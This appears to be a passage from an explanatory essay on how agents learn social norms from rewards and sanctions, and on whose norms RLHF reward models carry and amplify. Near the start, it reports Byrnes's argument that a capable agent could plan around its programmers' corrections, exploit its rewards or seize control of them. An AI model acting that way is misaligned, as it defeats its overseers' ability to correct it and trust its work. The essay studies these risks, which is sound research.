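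In later work, Byrnes calls the missing human drive Approval Reward. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* illustrates it with someone who takes pride in being honest and enjoys thinking of themselves that way. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) traces much of the disagreement about the danger of future AI to whether people expect it to have a similar drive. Such a drive might make an agent honest when nobody is looking. It might also make the agent take pride in whatever else its community admired, including a questionable norm, so using it to solve Byrnes's problem could make local norms harder to unlearn.

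In the discussion below Byrnes's 2025 critique, one reader suggested that a defender of Silver might say the sketch is incomplete, but researchers will be able to improve it before agents can do catastrophic damage. Byrnes agrees that trial and error works for now, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee its programmers' attempts to correct it and plan around them. He suspects that this problem has a solution, but says nobody knows whether it does.

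Another reader argued that agents which exploit their rewards would never become very capable, because they would learn to write papers that look good and programs that don't work, so developers would have to solve the problem to make progress. Byrnes replied that people could withhold the reward until they were sure of the result, for example until the money was in the bank. He thought this would produce capable and profitable agents without making them care about anyone, and would work until an agent could seize control of the reward.

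In a third reply, a reader argued that human feedback would deal with cases like the forced feedback, because an agent would be too weak to coerce anyone while its values were forming. The reader worried more that the agent would learn a complicated stand-in for the reward, which would go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes answered that continued learning usually corrects such errors, except when an action is irreversible or the agent deliberately avoids the situation.

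One reader suggested in reply that people care about the world because they inherit most of their learning from evolution and culture. An agent could not get such concern from its own rewards, the reader argued, so it would have to come from the agent's design or from imitation. Byrnes agreed that people learn a great deal from culture, but said that they copy others because they want to, and that this desire comes from reward.

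Neither side has an experiment that settles the question, because the agents do not yet exist. Their ordinary behaviour would be weak evidence, since an agent that cared about a norm and one that only expected punishment would act alike wherever people reliably enforced it. A more useful test would remove the reward and punishment, first without the agent's knowledge and then with it. An agent that obeyed the norm in the first case and stopped in the second was probably following it to gain the reward or avoid the punishment.

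## What does an agent learn from a community that rewards and punishes it?

In a simulated community, researchers can choose the norms, let agents learn under them, and then test a trained agent where nobody can punish it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) did this with agents that search for berries in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. They wanted to explain why human societies have so many rules about things with no direct material effect, such as hairstyles and hand gestures.

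### A taboo on a harmless berry

Each simulated population had 12 agents, eight of which shared a world for 1,000 steps at a time. Every agent had its own neural network, which started from random weights and received an image of the agent's immediate surroundings. The payoffs were as follows:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a berry | +4 |
| Eating a berry while poisoned | +1 |
| Taking a hit from another agent's punishing beam | −35 |
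| Using the beam on an agent that has broken a taboo | +15 |
| Using the beam on any other agent | −20 |

One colour of berry was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps after the agent ate it. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had poisoned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: no taboos, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. When an agent ate a taboo berry, it changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. The researchers set which berries were taboo, but the agents had to learn both to punish and to comply.

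Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. A taboo greatly reduced the time they spent poisoned, because punishment came sooner after eating than the poison's effects did. Each punishment of a taboo-breaker lowered the group's total score by 20 points, but once the agents had learned the system, the group still scored higher than it did without taboos.

The taboo on the harmless berry raised the group's earnings further, but only for part of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found an advantage over the single taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The advantage in the sixth period was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for ten comparisons.

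The researchers attribute the advantage of having two taboos to the order in which agents learned. Agents first stopped punishing at random, then became good at catching taboo-breakers, and only then learned to avoid taboo berries. Two taboos produced more offenders early on, which gave agents more practice at catching them, and the skill is the same whichever berry the offender ate. Later in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one, although twice as many were growing.

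Differences between populations give some support to this explanation. Populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79 under one taboo and −0.39 under two. With only 15 populations in each condition, the weaker correlation could be due to chance. The simulation also assumes that enforcement works the same way for every norm. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that the informal rules about how to punish vary substantially between human societies.

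Another simplification is that punishers profit. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* found that paying human participants to punish could reduce cooperation. This effect disappeared when punishers could take money only from people who had kept all of a sum they could have shared. Köster and colleagues' agents could punish anyone but profited only from punishing taboo-breakers, which may have prevented a similar reduction in cooperation.

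To find out what individual agents had learned, the researchers switched off learning and put a copy of each agent alone in a room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents from the groups with two taboos still avoided the harmless berry, even though no one was there to punish them. Because learning was off, the test can't show whether they would have dropped the norm with more experience. It also doesn't show that they valued the norm for itself, because in training an agent kept its changed colour after eating, so others could punish it later even if it had eaten alone.

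### Learning from everyone's punishments

The researchers decided what was taboo in the berry simulation, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the norms arise from the agents' own behaviour. A sanction is public here if every agent gets a record of it, including agents that were elsewhere when it happened.

Each agent contains a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees another agent doing. The classifier learns by supervised learning from a public record, which shows what each agent saw whenever another was in range and whether it punished. Not punishing counts as approval. The agent receives a bonus for punishing when the classifier estimates at least a 50% chance that the group disapproves, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when the estimate is lower. An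 action is therefore wrong in these communities only if the group has punished similar actions before.

In one game, 16 agents could replant berry patches as red, green or blue. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it filled, so everyone benefited from agreeing on a colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green.

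Over 20 runs, agents with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour than agents without it, and they earned more on average. But some groups settled on blue. If an ordinary berry is worth 1 and a favourite is worth 2, a red field gives the group an average of 1.5 per berry and a blue field gives 1. Once the new field had grown, changing from blue to red would leave half the agents better off and the other half no worse off. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that if agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who plant nothing, the classifier learns to label planting blue as approved, and the agents' later punishments keep the pattern in place.

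In the other game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean from a river, and the classifier again raised their earnings. The number of punishments did not fall in either game, so the gains came from a change in whom the agents punished. When each classifier learned only from the punishments its own agent had observed, groups still earned more than groups without classifiers, but less than groups whose classifiers learned from the full public record.

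The agents' own behavior changed the distribution of data the classifiers learned from. Once agents stop doing something because others punish it, the record contains no new examples of it, and the classifier may forget that the group disapproves. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because when training continued, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. Forgetting may have caused the fall, or it may be that some agents were still hitting cooperative agents by accident and the classifiers learned to recommend this. The researchers could not establish which was responsible.

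They suggest that self-driving cars could use a shared record of sanctions, such as honks, to adapt to driving customs in different cities. A classifier that stopped learning in one city would apply that city's customs in the next, so it would have to resume learning or be retrained from scratch.

### Learning rules by watching

An agent can also learn a norm without seeing anyone punish anyone. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), the learner has a model of what other agents want, so it can notice when they pass up something they would enjoy. It assumes that they all follow the same rules, and it updates its belief in each possible rule separately:

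new odds of the rule = old odds × P(action if the rule holds) / P(action if it doesn't).

Suppose the learner starts out believing there is a 5% chance that a rule forbids taking apples from a neighbour's land. It expects a hungry agent to walk past such an apple 90% of the time if the rule holds and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Each time the learner sees a hungry agent walk past one, the odds that the rule holds triple. They start at 1 to 19, and after six sightings they are 729 to 19, or about 97%. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's analysis, a learner had acquired a rule once its belief in the rule reached 95%.

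The main experiment put one learner among three experienced agents that followed five norms. The learner considered 68 possible rules. After 300 steps it had acquired 83% of the real norms on average, whereas agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it had acquired were real norms, so it would typically have picked up eight or nine other rules along with about four real norms.

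Some of these extra rules followed logically from the real ones, and others came from coincidence. The experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while more than 55% of it was dirty, and sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was that dirty. A real norm required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples, but the farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner often inferred that the norm did not exist.

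In a further experiment, older agents died and novices replaced them. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because a novice could learn it from all five other agents. Duties attached to a role, such as cleaning, tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps, because a novice could learn them only from the one other agent in the same role.

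The learner's speed depends on what its designers gave it, which included a fairly accurate model of the world and of the other agents' interests. They also gave it a motive to obey any rule it believed in, which avoids Byrnes's worry about agents that learn norms without caring about them. But when Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three novices together with no existing norms, the same motive led the novices to agree on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

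### What people learn from likes and from examples

People learn from both feedback and example. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outrage got twice the usual number of likes and shares one day, their predicted outrage was 2–3% higher on the next day they tweeted. Users with more politically extreme networks also expressed more outrage, after allowing for their own politics. The networks may not have caused this, because people who often express outrage may choose to follow more extreme accounts.

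Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 120 participants each. In the first, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a network new to them. For one group, nine of the tweets expressed outrage and had more likes than the neutral ones. The other group saw only neutral tweets. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average in both groups.

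On the first choice, before anyone had received feedback, the odds were about 5 to 1 in favour of outrage in the group that had seen outraged tweets and about 1.7 to 1 against it in the other group. Likes then raised the odds of choosing outrage by about 4% per choice in the first group and 10% in the second. Brady and colleagues conclude that people depend less on feedback when they can see what is normal. The first group may also have had less left to learn from likes, because it had largely chosen outrage from the start.

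Likes on a real platform depend on the platform's algorithm as well as the community's approval. Brady and colleagues point out that the algorithm affects how many people see a post, and therefore how much feedback it can get. A person or an agent learning from likes could mistake the company's decision for a norm among its users.

### Why a reward hides the norm

The agents in the berry simulation received their food and their punishments in the same currency. To see what this conceals, let r_g(a) be the average reward for action a in community g, and split it into two parts:

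r_g(a) = u(a) + n_g(a).

Here u is the effect that holds everywhere, such as the food value of a berry, and n_g is the local sanction, which is negative for punishment and positive for praise. For any number c,

r_g(a) = [u(a) + c] + [n_g(a) − c],

so we can move any amount from one part to the other without changing the reward. An agent that knows r_g exactly still doesn't know u or n_g.

As with the two offices' ratings of employees, a second community reveals only a difference, because subtracting the two rewards removes u:

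r_A(a) − r_B(a) = n_A(a) − n_B(a).

Suppose a berry is worth +1 as food, and people in village A punish anyone who eats it by 3 points. People in village B don't mind. The agent's reward for eating the berry is then −2 in A and +1 in B. At least three accounts fit these numbers:

| Account | Effect everywhere, u | Sanction in A | Sanction in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The berry is good, and A punishes eating it | +1 | −3 | 0 |
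| The berry is bad, and B praises eating it | −2 | 0 | +3 |
| The berry is very good, and both villages punish eating it | +4 | −6 | −3 |

The sanction in A is 3 points lower than in B in every row, and the agent can learn nothing more from the rewards. Adding villages doesn't help, because each one adds an unknown sanction along with its reward. With a thousand villages, the agent has a thousand rewards for the action but 1,001 unknowns, counting u. If every village punished eating the berry by 3 points, the agent would get −2 everywhere, just as it would if the berry were mildly poisonous and nobody minded people eating it.

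The agent can fill in the missing number with an assumption, but the assumption may be wrong. If the agent assumes that sanctions average out to zero across the two villages, it will estimate u as the average reward, −0.5, and conclude that a nutritious berry is slightly harmful.

Evidence from outside the reward is more useful for telling whether a berry is harmful or only taboo. A laboratory could measure its food value, or the agent could eat one where nobody would find out. The agent could also record sanctions separately from other rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues make this possible by assuming that every agent knows which events are sanctions. They acknowledge that this is less clear outside a simulation, where a driver may honk either to scold or to warn. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner can recognise a norm because it already knows what the others would enjoy. If it didn't know whether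 a berry was good to eat, it couldn't tell whether everyone walked past because eating it was taboo or because it was poisonous.

The equation also simplifies by assuming that u is the same everywhere. If people in village B are short of food, the berry may be worth more there, and the difference between the rewards will reflect hunger as well as norms.

Even an agent that could separate sanctions from the rest of its reward should not simply discard them. In Köster and colleagues' simulation, agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only because eating it was taboo. An agent that removed every punishment from its reward would keep eating poison, as agents did in the condition without taboos. The punishments for the two taboo berries were identical, so an agent could not tell from them which taboo protected it.

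### Moving to a village without the taboo

Suppose an agent has learned in village A that eating the berry earns −2 and walking past earns 0, so it always walks past. It then moves to village B, where eating the berry earns +1. If it never explores, it gets no new evidence about the berry and misses 1,000 points over the next 1,000 berries. The help desk's agent likewise got no new evidence after settling on fix B. No experiment described here moved agents between communities with different taboos, but the empty-room test shows that agents can take a taboo with them.

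An agent that explores will eventually notice the change. Suppose it eats 5% of the berries it meets regardless of its estimate, and after each one it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. After k berries in village B, the estimate is

1 − 3 × 0.9^k,

which first rises above zero when k = 11. Eating 11 berries at this rate takes about 220 encounters. From then on the agent eats every berry, so it earns about 790 points from the 1,000. But if the new village has the same taboo as village A, the agent will eat about 50 berries at −2 each and lose 100 points. With these numbers, exploring pays only if there is more than about an 11% chance that the new village lacks the taboo. It could be much more expensive if village A's taboo had been there to warn people about a deadly poison.

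The agent could instead watch the villagers first. Suppose that passers-by eat the berry half the time where it is allowed and 2% of the time where it is taboo. An agent that considers the two cases equally likely could watch ten people and start eating the berry if at least two of them do. It would be right about 99% of the time in a village without the taboo and 98% of the time in one with it. The table assumes that the agent never revises this decision.

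| Agent | Points from 1,000 berries, no taboo | Points from 1,000 berries, taboo |
|---|---|---|
| Always walks past | 0 | 0 |
| Eats 5% of berries to explore | About 790 | −100 |
| Watches ten people first | About 980 | About −30 |

Watching the villagers works well here because the agent knows how often people eat the berry in each kind of village. An agent trained only in village A would have had no reason to learn this, like the language models that ignored new names for Sokoban moves because the names had never varied in training. The villagers' behaviour can also mislead a visitor if, for example, they allow themselves berries that they forbid to outsiders.

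A community's norms can also change while the agent remains in it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of training an agent on children's stories to teach it social norms. Stories from ten or twenty years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion, and a robot that can't discard such norms quickly may help to preserve them.

### Goal misgeneralisation

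The agent that keeps avoiding the berry illustrates a more general failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. The training reward had not distinguished between reaching the coin and reaching the end, because the two had always happened together.

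*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a companion that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that companion too, even though it was losing reward, which shows that imitating others can itself be a misgeneralised goal.

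In both experiments the reward matched what the designers wanted, which distinguishes this failure from the flawed proxies discussed earlier. The berry agent's reward also accurately reflected the consequences of eating the berry in village A. "Avoid this berry" and "avoid whatever people here punish" led to the same behaviour there, but only the second goal would have served the agent well in village B. Training in several villages with different taboos would have separated the two goals, except for any taboo that all the training villages shared.

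An agent that avoids the berry may also have the right goal and an outdated belief. Removing the punishment and letting the agent know, as suggested earlier, would help distinguish this from a goal of avoiding the berry. If the agent understands that the taboo has gone and still refuses the berry, avoiding it has become a goal. Köster and colleagues' empty-room test can't distinguish these cases, because the agents were not learning and had no evidence that the taboo had gone.

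## Whose norms do today's reward models carry, and how does that differ from a biased corpus?

In RLHF, raters' approval reaches a language model only through the reward model, whereas the agents in the berry simulation received their community's punishments directly. The norms in the reward therefore depend on who the raters were and what the developers asked them to judge. They also depend on pretraining, because developers usually build reward models from existing language models.

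### From a pool of raters to one score

The instructions given to raters partly determine what counts as good before any rating begins. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how preferences were collected for three reward models used with image generators. Raters for ImageReward scored each picture for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the pictures consistently with those scores. Raters for HPS had to prioritize image quality over the match with the prompt. PickScore's data came from anonymous visitors to a web application, who wrote their own prompts and chose the picture they preferred.

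The choice of raters matters too, but outsiders can rarely check it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that little information is available about the raters behind most reward data sets.

Suppose that people in group X prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and people in group Y do so 30% of the time. If a developer recruits equal numbers from both groups, 55% of the comparisons will favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in scores that best fits a share p is

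r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

| Raters | Comparisons favouring A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 from group X, 50 from group Y | 55% | +0.20 |
| 30 from group X, 70 from group Y | 45% | −0.20 |
| 100 people who are each nearly indifferent | 55% | +0.20 |

Replacing 20 of the 100 raters reverses the reward, even though nobody has changed their mind. The fitted gap is also the same whether a community is deeply split over A or hardly cares about it.

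Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that raters disagree with one another 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons, though they add that much of this is probably random error. Averaging is the right way to handle random error, but when people really do disagree, it produces a score that may suit neither side.

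### Whose opinions the scores match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The survey data show how people in 60 social groups answered. The comparison works as follows:

1. The reward model scores every possible answer to a question.
2. A softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, with larger shares for higher scores.
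3. The distance between these shares and the shares of real people who chose each answer gives an alignment value, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

On a second data set, PRISM, the reward models' alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Some of this range may come from the scale of the scores, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten doesn't change which answers it prefers but moves nearly the whole share to one answer.

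On the survey questions, the ranking of groups by how well they matched the model was similar for all seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and hardly similar at all for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South who had less formal education. That doesn't show that such people did the rating, because a reward model can also acquire opinions from pretraining.

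Elle then tried to correct the mismatch by prompting. Some prompts described a member of the target group, some told the model to answer as one, and some included a survey question with the group given as the answer. Most reward models matched the group better without these prompts. On a separate test of stereotypes, prompting made two models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one model less likely. A plausible reason prompting failed is that the training comparisons seldom identify who the answer is for, so the reward model isn't trained to score the same answer differently for different people.

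### Stereotypes that cancel out in the average

Reward models can also have biases that don't show up in a single summary figure. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 models, five of them in depth. One of its tests, StereoSet, offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text. The table gives the results for Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded reward model, with the paper's log-odds converted to percentages.

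| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Share where the stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure looks neutral because the preferences point in opposite directions. The religion figure is uncertain because it comes from only 78 pairs, but the gender result is typical. Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 clearly preferred gender stereotypes and none clearly preferred the opposite. On race they split evenly, seven each way.

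Ghazaryan and Dönmez infer that current preference data reduces racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and jobs. If so, the reward reflects a particular view of which stereotypes are unacceptable. Models that scored higher on RewardBench, the standard ranking of reward models, tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56 across 24 models) and religious ones (0.52). But the correlation disappeared among models built on the same family of language models, which suggests that the starting model matters more than the score.

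Some of these biases may not reflect anyone's norms. On WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence, six of the 16 reward models favoured men, four favoured women and six showed no clear preference. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the differences largely to chance features of individual training runs. One model with almost no bias on WinoGender had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five they studied closely. Results also depend on the test format. The share of StereoSet pairs in which another model, InternLM2-7B, preferred the anti-stereotype fell from 59% to 45% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation.

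Without the explicit instruction, that model's avoidance of stereotypes also led it to score an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. The other four models did so in only 5% to 13%.

### What image rewards do to a picture

Unlike these tests, an experiment by Abdel Magid and colleagues examined what happens when a system optimises for the biased score. They used image generators, which turn random noise into a picture. They searched for noise that would make a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt said only "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise the reward, without changing the prompt or the generator, and classified the person's apparent race before and after.

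With HPS as the reward, 89.2% of the people who did not look White at the start looked White at the end, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who looked White at the start nearly always still did at the end. When the researchers lowered the reward instead, most of the people who did not look White at the start kept their original appearance.

CLIP learned to match pictures with captions and received no ratings, so its 36.2% comes from fixed data. HPS's developers fine-tuned CLIP on raters' rankings, which seem to have made an existing tendency much stronger. Ratings don't always have this effect. PickScore's developers also started from a CLIP-based model, but PickScore showed a smaller preference for White subjects than HPS did. The comparison is rough because the rewards use different scales and the race classifier relied on CLIP.

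Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a filter flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. The experiment doesn't show whether this came from the tastes of PickScore's anonymous raters, the pictures they had to choose from, or both.

The image reward models also tended to score images of men higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and images of women higher for jobs that mostly women do there. A user in another country who asks for a picture of a doctor has no reason to want it to reflect the US labour market.

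### Dialect

Dialect allows a more direct test because the same content can be written in two dialects. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 items from RewardBench and used fixed rules to translate them into African American Language, the variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. They checked how often 17 reward models gave the higher score to the answer marked as better. Average accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model preferred a refusal when someone asked in mainstream English for their partner's phone PIN, but preferred an answer revealing a PIN when the request was in African American Language.

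All 17 models also scored the mainstream English answers higher than their rule-based translations into African American Language. On pairs written by people, however, only six models favoured mainstream English, while nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. The rule-based translations may have lost points partly because they sounded unnatural. Speakers who checked one set of the rules rated its output about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

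A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), also found no uniform penalty. It gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, with identical answers. Eight models showed a significant preference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, they favoured the mainstream version for problems about algorithms and the African American version for logic and planning. The effects were small. Together, the two studies suggest that reward models treat dialects inconsistently, not that they always penalise one.

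### Values that come from pretraining

Raters are only one source of a reward model's preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma models. They gave each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. The Llama group gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma group to words about love and friendship. Two were trained by the same developer on the same comparisons, yet one ranked variations of "Freedom" highest and the other variations of "Love".

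The Llama and Gemma language models already differed in this way before anyone trained them on preferences. To see how long the difference lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing after roughly the first third of training. Larger data sets left a smaller gap, and removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

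Pretraining can therefore influence RLHF in two ways. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model, and the reward model is also initialized from a pretrained model. Reducing the penalty weakens only the first influence.

### Whether a corpus is any freer of local norms

The differences between Llama and Gemma show that a model can acquire values without a reward. Researchers were studying language models' values before they turned to reward models. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who assembled the American survey questions that Elle later used, compared language models' answers with those of different social groups. Durmus and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with opinions from around the world. Reviewing this research, Elle concludes that language models consistently have social and political leanings, but warns that their answers change with the wording of the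 prompt and that they sometimes refuse to answer, which is one reason to examine reward scores instead.

Newer work directly measures how well a model predicts text. In *The Dialect Tax*, nine base models, which had received no preference training, all predicted African American Language less well than mainstream English, giving each correct token a probability about 43% lower on average. Elle also calculated how training on each text would change the model's weights. The same problem written in two dialects produced less similar changes than two unrelated problems in mainstream English. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters had almost the same effect, so the cause may be unfamiliar spelling and grammar.

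A corpus therefore carries norms too, but in a different form.

| | Pretraining corpus | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Searchable if published, but far too long to read | Quick to query, but a score comes without a reason |
| Mixture of sources | Many communities' writing, often with clues to its origin | One score for each answer |
| Age | Documents from many periods, up to a cut-off date | Recent judgements, on top of an older corpus |
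| Effect of a majority | The model copies how often each view appears | The model moves towards the higher-scoring answer |

Researchers can trace a phrase back to documents if the corpus is published. Olmo 3's developers released the data for their open model, which was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, but many companies don't release theirs. A reward model is easier to test exhaustively, as the search through every word in the vocabulary shows, though researchers can't tell from it which raters or documents led to "Freedom".

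A corpus can contain opposite customs. A text about Madrid may use *vosotros* and one about Mexico City *ustedes*, and a model can learn which form belongs in which setting. Raters' comparisons could preserve the same information if each were labeled with its setting and the reward model used the label. Without those labels, the reward model combines both customs into one preference.

A developer can replace an outdated norm sooner in a reward model than in a corpus, because new comparisons cost much less to collect than a new corpus. But a reward model also gives a small team of raters, such as InstructGPT's, a great deal of influence, whereas a corpus contains the work of a vast number of writers, even if some places and languages contribute far more than others.

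### How a small majority becomes a large one

The last row of the table can be made exact. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer A to B, and that the starting model already answers A 55% of the time and B 45%. RLHF then has the following effect:

1. The Bradley–Terry fit gives r(A) − r(B) = log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.
2. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), which multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.20/β), or (0.55/0.45)^(1/β).
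3. The starting odds are 0.55/0.45, so the final odds of A are (0.55/0.45)^(1 + 1/β).

| Price of moving, β | Odds of A to B | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 68 | 98.5% |
| 0.01 | More than 600 million | Almost 100% |

A model that minimises log-loss on answers written in the same proportions would give A 55% of the time. Slocum and colleagues proved the general form of this result. They put the usual range of β between 0.01 and 0.1, where the majority answer displaces most or all of the minority answer. DPO has the same optimum, so an algorithm that learns only from stored comparisons can amplify a majority just as much.

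Small differences between communities' norms therefore become large differences between their models. For example, two towns might start with the same model, which gives each of two answers half the time, but 55% of raters prefer answer A in the first town and 45% in the second. With β = 0.1, the first town's trained model gives A 88% of the time and the second's gives it 12%, a gap of 76 percentage points compared with 10 between the raters.

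The calculation assumes that there are only two answers, that the reward model fits the raters exactly, and that training reaches the best policy. It also assumes that the scores keep the scale of the Bradley–Terry fit. If a developer doubles every score, β = 0.1 has the effect that β = 0.05 had before.

Amplification also depends on the starting model. Suppose that model gives A 99% of the time but 80% of raters prefer B. With β = 1, the trained model keeps the pattern it learned from the corpus and still gives A 96% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives B almost every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the loss of minority answers "preference collapse" and attributes it to one-sided starting models. It reports the effect in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

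The same process applies to habits nobody asked raters about. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if a trait is more common among a starting model's high-scoring answers than among all its answers, stronger optimisation makes it even more common. If people in one office write "Dear colleague" in most of their best reports, a reward for good reports could make the greeting almost universal.

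A trained model can also be less one-sided than its raters. If 99% of them prefer A and β = 2, a model that initially chose A 55% of the time ends up choosing it 92% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that whether the optimum is too concentrated depends on the reward, the starting model and the human responses used for comparison.

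Concentration is sometimes an improvement. When 55% of raters choose the correct answer and the rest make mistakes, a model that gives the correct answer 90% of the time is better than one that copies the mistakes. The formula has the same effect whether raters disagree because many got a sum wrong or because their customs differ.

### Whether trained models lose variety as predicted

If preference training concentrates answers, a model's outputs should become less varied after it. For example, when Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for short stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

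In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 lost at each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
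|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The 23-point fall during DPO in the Instruct version fits the prediction. The larger falls during supervised fine-tuning come from training on fixed examples, which preserves variety only if the examples are varied. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on examples from more sources. After that training, it had recovered some of the lost variety.

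The formula concerns rewards fitted to people's preferences, while much of RL-Zero's training used answers that a program could check, so RL-Zero's small loss doesn't contradict it. Such a check gives all correct answers the same reward, so it doesn't directly favour any of them. Training can still settle on whichever correct method is already most common. On school mathematics problems, the Instruct version's reinforcement learning stage reduced variety by 37% of the base model's level.

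Some of the lost variety was also worth losing, because it consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

That separation isn't possible for questions about values, because they have no agreed correct answer. On PRISM, which includes contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of its variety, yet its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, whereas the Instruct version's answers largely agreed. Answers can therefore be worded similarly and still express different opinions. A direct test of the formula would need to start with a known split among raters and count the opinions in the trained model's answers.

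Most of the Think version's loss occurred before its own preference training. An earlier reward may still have contributed, because DeepSeek R1, one of the two models that supplied the Think version's examples, was itself trained with reward.

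## What happens when a deployed system learns from users it can influence?

A reward model's standard stops changing when its raters finish work. A company can keep the standard up to date by training on its users' reactions, which cost almost nothing to collect. But the system's answers can change what those users believe, enjoy or notice, and so can influence the reactions it learns from. Two companies have described what happened when they trained products this way.

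### OpenAI's thumbs-up reward

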